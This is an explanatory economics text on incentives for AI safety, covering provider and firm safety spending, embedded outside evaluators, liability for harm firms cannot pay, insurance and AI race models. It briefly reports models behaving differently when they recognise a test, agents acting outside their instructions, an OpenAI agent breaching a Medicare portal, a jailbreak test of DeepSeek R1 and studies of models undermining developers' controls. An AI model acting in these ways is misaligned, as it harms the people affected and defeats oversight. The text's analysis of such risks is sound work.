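Most businesses that use AI rent a model from a frontier AI laboratory, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that builds the most capable models, and connect it to their own products. A customer can read what the model writes, but did not see how the laboratory trained it and can test only the situations it thinks of. Safety is therefore a hidden quality, like the condition of a used car in Akerlof's market. A business whose chatbot answers thousands of questions a day will soon notice common mistakes, but may not learn about a rare one until it does damage.

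The business that buys the model often pays for that damage. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had given wrong advice about refunds. Businesses therefore have a reason to want safer models, and providers may be able to charge more for them.

### One provider and ten competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one AI provider serves several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, which makes the model safer for every firm. Each firm then bargains separately with the provider over its fee, decides how much safety training to add to its own version, and chooses how much to produce. The firms bear the cost of accidents, as a travel agency would if its chatbot gave bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider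 bears none of this cost, but it can charge more for a safer model because firms gain more from using it.

Suppose ten firms use the model, and accidents cost each firm 100/s million dollars, where s is the number of units of safety in that firm's version. A firm can add a unit for $1 million, so it will want 10 units in all, as in the earlier calculation. If the provider spends x million dollars on general safety training, every firm receives √(x + 1) units. The square root reflects Tsoy's assumption that this training carries over only partly to each firm's own work. Suppose also that the model saves each firm $40 million before accidents and safety spending, and that the provider and the firm split equally what is left after those costs.

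| Provider spends | Units each firm receives | Units each firm adds | Safety spending by everyone | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 9 | $90m | $105m |
| $5.25m | 2.5 | 7.5 | $80.25m | $107.25m |
| $24m | 5 | 5 | $74m | $101m |

The provider earns most by spending $5.25 million, although $24 million would be best for the industry. Compared with spending nothing, $24 million would save the ten firms $40 million on their own safety training, but the provider would collect only $20 million of that in higher fees. The firms could all gain by sharing the cost of the extra work. But they bargain one at a time, after the provider has spent its money, and they face much the same difficulty as the four shipowners did in paying for a lighthouse.

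Each firm ends up with 10 units of safety in all three rows. Low spending by the provider therefore causes no extra accidents here, but it wastes money, because ten firms separately pay for work the provider could have done once. With more than 40 such firms, the provider would spend enough to take them all past 10 units, and the firms would add nothing themselves. Accidents would then rise if the provider spent too little.

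Tsoy also finds that firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. If the ten firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical, three quarters of what a firm gains from having fewer accidents comes out of its rivals' profits. Total profit would be highest if each firm stopped at 5 units, but competition takes them all to 10. Customers benefit from lower prices, and when their gain is included, the best level is about 9.7 units, close to the level competition produces.

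Competition does not always help, because it also lowers the profits that make safety worth protecting. Tsoy finds that adding competitors can reduce total investment. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), which uses a different set-up, finds that tougher price competition leads firms to use less data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a firm's own work.

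In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum standard never lowers safety if regulators enforce it perfectly. If they made the provider in the example spend $24 million, the industry's total bill would fall by $6.25 million, and so would the provider's profit. A much stricter standard might drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues had earlier found that a weak safety rule could lower safety, but they modeled one provider and one firm, and left out competition between firms and bargaining over fees.

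Tsoy studies errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The main welfare measure also leaves out harm that accidents do to the firms' customers. Most importantly for safety as a hidden quality, the firms know how much the provider has spent when they bargain. If they did not know, a provider that spent $5.25 million would receive the same fee as one that spent nothing, so it would have no reason to spend anything. Each firm would then have to add nine units itself, and the total bill would rise to $90 million.

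### What buyers have rewarded

Rohlfs and colleagues could estimate what drivers would pay for airbags because carmakers added them to cars that otherwise hardly changed. AI developers usually change capability, price and safety together, so it is hard to estimate what businesses would pay for safety alone. The available evidence mostly shows which failures buyers notice and which they have been willing to overlook.

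Buyers do notice errors. In a survey published by the consultancy McKinsey in November 2025, about half of the respondents whose organisations used AI reported at least one bad consequence, and nearly a third of respondents reported harm from inaccurate output. Businesses can find inaccurate output by checking the model's work, so markets should be best at reducing this kind of failure. However, buyers who report a problem in a survey may not be willing to pay to avoid it.

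Buyers seem to care less about safeguards that protect other people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download and run it. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on it, and it blocked none of them. Microsoft and Amazon had already added it to their cloud services, within two weeks of its release. Their customers may still have cared about safety, since a firm that runs an open-weight model can add its own filters. But a firm that rents a model loses very little if the model would also help a criminal.

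Free models also weaken the incentive to spend on safety in Tsoy's analysis. A provider that charges no fees cannot recover its safety spending through them, so it would spend nothing beyond the baseline. Developers who give models away may still sell a hosted version or care about their reputation, but they earn no fees from firms that download a copy.

A public scandal does not always deter new customers either. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Within a week the United States Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for three rivals. Officials had presumably negotiated the contract before the scandal, so it is weak evidence about buyers in general, but it does show that one very large customer did not think the episode justified a delay.

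Developers have nevertheless given up some progress for safety. After a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes these decisions as coming amid growing alarm among researchers and company leaders that people could lose control of AI. Customers may have added to the pressure, but the slowdown doesn't measure how much they would pay for safety. It also came after the incidents had become public, much as Boeing's heaviest costs came after regulators grounded the 737 MAX.

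### Letting evaluators inside

Used-car sellers can reassure buyers by paying an honest mechanic to certify the car. The nearest equivalent for AI is a small group of outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before its public release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem with no counterpart in the car market, since an engine does not run differently when a mechanic inspects it.

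Companies also controlled what evaluators could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Buyers learn little from a good evaluation if the seller could have blocked a bad one.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access as part of a proposal to slow AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team such access. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

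| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the staff in advance | No general right in the published terms |
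| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Evaluator may comment on redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that quotes the company, describes the terms at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

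OpenAI's terms are tighter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides any request for more access. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

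Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because they can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

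### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of what an evaluator can tell the public. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because each generation of models could then help build the next one faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

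In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

METR also made its own estimate over eleven weeks ending in late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate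 from one set of test scores was 1.9, but fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than in the embedding terms it announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

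The redactions may well have been reasonable, since information that speeds up a rival could make the danger worse. But they require readers to trust METR's judgement, so the value of its findings depends on how much reason readers have to trust it.

### Conditions for a trustworthy certificate

A certificate is useful to buyers if the certifier can tell good products from bad, has seen enough of the product, gains nothing by flattering the seller and can publish bad news. METR's record is strongest on the last of these. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence. Buyers learn more from this kind of assessment than from a pass or fail.

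Independence is harder to judge. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although the company gave it free use of its models, and Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI. That removes the most common reason for a certifier to please a client. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR had disclosed these ties itself. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, which address some concerns about publication but do not give METR a right to continued access.

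Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful, even if nobody pays it. Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks even less like certification, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Nobody yet knows exactly what a certificate should measure. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company can train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company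 Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Without a common measure, buyers cannot compare providers the way they can certified used cars. METR has studied the pace of research at Anthropic, while Transluce will study how well OpenAI's tests catch deception. Neither study would let a customer rank the two companies' models, so a good report on one company puts little commercial pressure on the other.

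The evaluators have also chosen questions that matter more to the public than to most customers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. A travel agency would learn almost nothing from the answer about whether its chatbot will misstate the rules on cancelled bookings. If a model escaped control, most of the people it harmed would never have bought it, so the agency has little reason to pay for their safety, just as a driver has little reason to pay for a lower bonnet that protects pedestrians.

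## Oil wells, nuclear reactors and AI developers: harm greater than a firm can pay for

People injured by a product they never bought can still sue its producer. If the upstairs neighbours could recover all their losses from a boiler explosion, the boiler maker would have as much reason to protect them as to protect its customers. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, therefore works much like a Pigouvian tax. It requires less foresight from officials than a tax does, because a court has to value only the harm that has already happened.

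Liability works only if the victims can find out what hurt them, prove who did it and afford to sue. Most people downwind of America's coal plants could not do this. The firm must also have enough money to pay, but an oil driller, a reactor owner or an AI developer could cause more harm than everything it owns is worth.

### Why a firm ignores harm it can't pay for

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion could cause an accident that costs strangers $10 billion. The accident would bankrupt the firm, but so would one that cost strangers $1 billion. The firm has no financial reason to care about the difference, so it counts at most a tenth of the harm. It may count even less if its owners can take money out before an accident, or if banks have a claim on its assets ahead of the victims. Lawyers call such firms judgment-proof because no court judgment can make them pay in full. Shavell (1986) analyzed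 how they behave in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

In the earlier safety-spending example, expected harm was 100/s, with both harm and the firm's spending, s, in millions of dollars, and the efficient amount to spend was $10 million. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm spends only $3.2 million. If an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, the lower spending raises its probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 316.

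The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table is based on the assumption that a court would correctly set the required spending at $10 million.

| Firm's assets | Safety spending under strict liability | Safety spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
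| $1 billion | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $4 billion | $6.3 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |

A negligence rule gives the $4 billion firm a stronger incentive to spend on safety than strict liability does, because spending the full $10 million frees it from liability. Under strict liability, extra spending only makes an accident less likely. But the $1 billion firm spends just $3.2 million under either rule. Meeting the negligence standard would cost it $10 million, while spending $3.2 million and risking bankruptcy costs it $6.3 million on average.

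Judgment-proof firms also take on projects that should not go ahead. Suppose an activity earns $15 million before the costs of safety and accidents. Even with the best precautions, those costs total $20 million, so nobody should do it. The $1 billion firm still expects to make $8.7 million. A negligence rule has a similar weakness even for a firm that could pay, because a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. In this example, it would spend $10 million on precautions and keep $5 million.

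Such firms have little reason to buy insurance by choice. If the $1 billion firm bought $10 billion of cover at a fair price, nine tenths of its premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, so that firms pay for all the expected harm through their premiums. If the insurer can check a firm's precautions and charge accordingly, this also leads the firm to take the right ones. If the insurer can't, a fully insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, because it no longer risks its own assets. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

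A minimum-asset rule avoids that problem but can exclude firms that ought to operate. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but its expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million would shut out some who would gladly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that both remedies can improve firms' decisions but may keep out firms with few assets.

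### Texas oil wells

Many oil drilling firms could not pay for the damage they might do. According to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, over 15 million Americans live less than a mile from an oil or gas well, and many of these wells are run by small firms with one or very few wells. An old well has to be plugged, or it can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the usual cost at $20,000 to $180,000 a well. In Texas, the smallest fifth of producers each had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, so plugging a single well could cost more than they took in all year.

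In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to have a bond or similar guarantee. Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, starting in March 2002. A bond is a kind of insurance: a bonding company promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the operator does not clean up. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that a bond's price depended on the operator's safety record and ability to pay for damage.

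*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used these renewal dates to measure the effect. The state's oil regulator assigned each firm its renewal month, and firms with different months had similar output, so a firm due to renew in April could be compared with one that had until December. The paper's *Online Appendix* reports how many firms left the industry each year, counting each year from March.

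| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, when the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule hardly affected the largest firms, as the theory predicts, since they already had a lot to lose. The smaller firms that stayed cut their output by about 5% when they had to get a bond. Their output did not measurably change at renewal in the three years before or after. Many firms also transferred wells to other operators in the two months before their deadline.

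Environmental results improved too. Firms leaving the industry went from abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month to about three, and violations of the state's rules fell by about 23%. These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the comparison of renewal dates, but the American Economic Association reports that violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers and not among large ones. The small drillers with the worst records were the most likely to leave. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production, and Boomhower found that much of the lost production was expensive oil whose total cost may have exceeded its value.

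The bonds were still small. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* puts the bond for an operator with one to ten wells at $25,000. Plugging ten wells could cost between $200,000 and $1.8 million, so the bond would cover at most an eighth of the cost. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year around the start of the pandemic, leaving many abandoned wells. An advocacy group's director told the Observer that taxpayers would have to pay to plug them.

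Firms can also get rid of a liability by selling it to a poorer firm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. The new owners produced about as much from the wells but were less likely to plug them. A rule that covers only large firms would make such sales more attractive.

### Nuclear power

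A reactor accident could do far more harm than an oil well, and private insurers would not fully cover it when the American nuclear industry began. In 1957 a government study estimated that a severe accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, but insurers offered only $60 million of cover. That year Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government money to the private insurance and capped total liability at the sum. Victims could recover at most 8% of the worst loss in the study.

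Congress later replaced the government's money with a shared pool. Owners must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments over several years. With some 95 reactors, this makes about $16 billion available. The owners' liability ends there, though Congress has promised to consider further help if the harm is greater.

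The Act makes more money available to victims but weakens the incentive to be careful. Without it, an owner worth $5 billion with one reactor could lose everything in lawsuits after an accident. Under the Act, that owner pays its insurance premiums and about $166 million, the same as if the accident had happened at someone else's reactor. The $166 million is about 1% of the harm from a $16 billion accident. But without the Act, victims could not have collected $16 billion from a company worth $5 billion.

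Economists disagree about how much the liability cap is worth to the nuclear industry. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. Such estimates can differ enormously because there have been too few severe accidents to know how likely they are.

Japan did not cap liability for nuclear accidents, but a company can still pay only what it has. The government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident of 2011 would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion. More than a third of that was for dismantling the reactors, and the rest was roughly seven times the American pool. The owner, Tepco, could not pay, and the state took control of it in 2012.

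Owners have other reasons to avoid an accident, since a meltdown destroys the reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. The accident also hurt every other American reactor owner, even the careful ones, because the public and regulators lost confidence in the whole industry.

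Later that year the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own members. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the reports confidential but shares the grades with the companies' chief executives, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the others. The industry's insurer, which the companies own, also uses the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees described the arrangement in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

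INPO's record is encouraging, but its effect is hard to separate from other changes. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, while reactors' output rose from a little over half of the maximum to about 90%. Government regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to compare. Electricity deregulation also gave owners more to gain from running plants reliably. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse, and may have improved, when private companies bought reactors from regulated utilities.

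At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had complained for years about poor management, but little changed. Government regulators closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then sent the company a harsh assessment, and its two top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depends partly on the government's power to step in. Mutual inspection also did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the government's inspectors had missed.

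### Anthropic's filing and the limits of insurance

Frontier AI laboratories now face the problem that reactor owners faced in 1957. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also said that one insurer or even the whole industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*), and that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

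Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in an IPO filing, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Anthropic is much richer than a Texas driller and could pay for harm that would ruin most firms. But much of an AI company's value comes from the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe out that value just when victims were trying to collect. At the $7 million to $13 million per life that typical car buyers were willing to pay, an accident that killed 100,000 people would do $700 billion to $1.3 trillion of harm, which few companies could pay. If AI killed everybody, nobody would be left to sue, so liability can't deter companies from risking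 that outcome.

Anthropic's IPO filing was written to protect investors, who can lose only what they put in. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it includes little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. This would help people judge the danger, but those who neither buy from the company nor own its shares still couldn't respond by refusing its price or selling their stake.

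Insurers are withdrawing from smaller AI risks. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to ordinary business policies to exclude harm from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Two of the clauses exclude bodily injury and property damage. A lawyer who works on insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, probably as a step towards adopting them.

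The withdrawal makes sense because insurance depends on losses not all happening together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million and will almost never pay more than $140 million. Now suppose all the businesses use one AI model, and there is a 1% chance that a single flaw costs each of them $1 million. The expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer pays either nothing or $10 billion.

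An exclusion leaves the cost with the business that uses the model, so the business may pay more for a safer one. But a small travel agency without insurance may also be judgment-proof, in which case an injured stranger bears the loss.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes four policies to build a robust AI insurance market and so speed up the adoption of AI. More cover could do that by letting cautious businesses share the risk, but cover makes AI safer only if insurers charge careless customers more or refuse to insure them.

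### Could an insurer act as a regulator?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm instead of just spreading its cost. Insurance always gives the customer less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can offset this by leaving the customer with part of the loss, basing each customer's premium on its risk, inspecting its operations, requiring safety measures or paying for safety research. But insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, or encourage firms to meet safety requirements only on paper and hide information.

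Trout concludes that insurance is most useful when a firm could do catastrophic harm to strangers, because customers put less pressure on the firm over such risks and managers are more likely to underestimate them. When the harm would fall on customers, they may already demand safety, which leaves less for an insurer to correct. The frontier AI industry fits the first case well. Trout lists several things that weaken developers' incentives to be safe, including competition for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that benefits rivals.

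Trout does not expect the market to produce the right insurance without government help. Trout recommends requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, through one specialised insurer that they would ideally own together, much like the nuclear industry's mutual insurer. The proposal would also bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries, because the firm that caused the harm would still be paying for it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

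Reactors are easier to insure than AI models. INPO's engineers know what a well-run plant looks like, but AI evaluators have no settled way to test whether a model might escape human control. If the insurer cannot tell a careful laboratory from a careless one, it has to charge both the same, and compulsory cover could then weaken the incentive to be careful, as Shavell warned. A single insurer would at least not lose business to less strict competitors.

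### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian publication Information Age, reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

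Australians who rely on Medicare had not chosen OpenAI's agent and had no contract with OpenAI that would have let them demand a safer one. Liability was therefore the obvious way to make the company take the harm to them into account, but it would have worked poorly. People can't sue over a breach they haven't heard of, and minor effects lead to small damages even if the same behaviour could do enormous harm elsewhere.

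In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The firm would pay while it still had the money. Suppose a kind of failure causes a $1 million incident 99 times out of 100 and a $10 billion disaster once. A firm worth $1 billion would escape $9 billion of the disaster's cost. Adding about $91 million to the damages for each smaller incident would make up the difference.

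Under Weil's proposal, courts would have to guess how often such incidents turn into disasters and distinguish warnings from ordinary mistakes. If they confused the two, developers might spend heavily on preventing harmless errors that look alarming. Large penalties would give companies another reason to keep incidents quiet, so the proposal would work much better with a duty to report them.

### The case against strict liability

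In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that existing law was enough. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote. *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, the Talking Points Memo article that quoted him, disagreed but treated liability as a key question, because technology companies had so often left others to bear their costs.

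Existing liability may work well for a chatbot that gives harmful advice, because the harm is limited and the victim knows where it came from. It is less reliable if courts hesitate to treat software as a product, as American courts often have. Even strict liability can't do what Sacks expects if a $1 billion firm causes a $10 billion accident, because the firm can't pay for all the harm.

Others think strict liability would deter too much. A developer captures only part of the benefit of its work, but under strict liability it would pay for all of the harm. Suppose a new model would bring the world $50 billion of benefits and $8 billion of expected harm, and the developer would earn $5 billion from it. On average, the release would leave the world $42 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $3 billion, so it would cancel the release. William Nordhaus estimated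 in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the gains from their innovations, so the gap between what a developer earns and what the world gains could be large.

This argument doesn't excuse every firm whose customers gain more than they pay. In the $60 market, buyers received half the surplus, but a tax on the smoke still led to the efficient quantity, because the price of the last unit equaled what that unit was worth to its buyer. The argument is strongest when a developer faces an all-or-nothing choice about releasing a model, or when the benefits go to people who never pay for them, such as researchers who build on its discoveries.

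Even then, exempting the developer from liability for the harm is a crude remedy, because it helps the most dangerous projects most. If the government instead paid the developer $4 billion for the release and kept it fully liable, the developer would earn $1 billion and would still save a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevented. But the government would have to know roughly how large the uncaptured benefits were, and developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

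Another objection concerns harm that a customer causes on purpose. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal, the developer and the hospital could each have prevented it, and as Coase argued about smoke, the developer's precaution may not be the cheapest. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House that year, proposed voluntary certification of developers by private bodies that the government oversees. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

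Developers might accept strict standards in exchange for that protection, which would spare them from guessing what a jury would later call careless. The public would lose little by giving up lawsuits over a catastrophe that no developer could pay for, provided the certificate required real precautions. It would lose more by giving up lawsuits over moderate harms, which developers can afford to pay for and which liability deters well. The protection would do nothing about a case like the Medicare breach, where the company's own agent did the damage.

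Shavell compared liability with regulation in a 1984 article and found that each suits different conditions. Liability works better when firms know more about their risks than regulators do, as AI developers usually do. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, as in the worst AI accidents. For cases that meet both sets of conditions, Shavell recommended using both. Regulators would require the precautions they understand, and courts would hold firms liable for the rest. Meeting the official minimum would not by itself excuse a firm that knew of a danger the rules had missed.

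## Competing AI laboratories and a shared risk of catastrophe

An AI catastrophe too large for any company to pay for would probably destroy the company that caused it, and its rivals too. Frontier AI laboratories therefore have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on courts or insurers. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would back a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard when each company would rather slow down.

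### The first model of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the problem in 2016. Each team in the model has a level of capability and decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance of catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit the 2016 paper with first showing formally how an AI race could become a race to the bottom.

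Suppose capability and precautions are both measured from 0 to 1, and the chance of catastrophe falls steadily from 100% with no precautions to zero with full precautions. If team A leads team B by 0.3 and the losing team gets nothing, A can take precautions of just under 0.3 and win whatever B does. If A took more, B could win by taking few enough. A therefore stops just under 0.3, which leaves about a 70% chance of catastrophe. If the teams are level, each undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions.

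In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and every level is equally likely, each takes precautions of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that level, a small cut would reduce a team's chance of surviving a win by as much as it improved its chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is 50%. If both teams can see the gap between them, the leader's precautions equal that gap, which averages one third, so the chance of catastrophe averages 67%.

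### Why each laboratory goes faster than all of them would like

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one decision and faces no rule. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) how much faster competing laboratories go than they would under a rule that bound them all. Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

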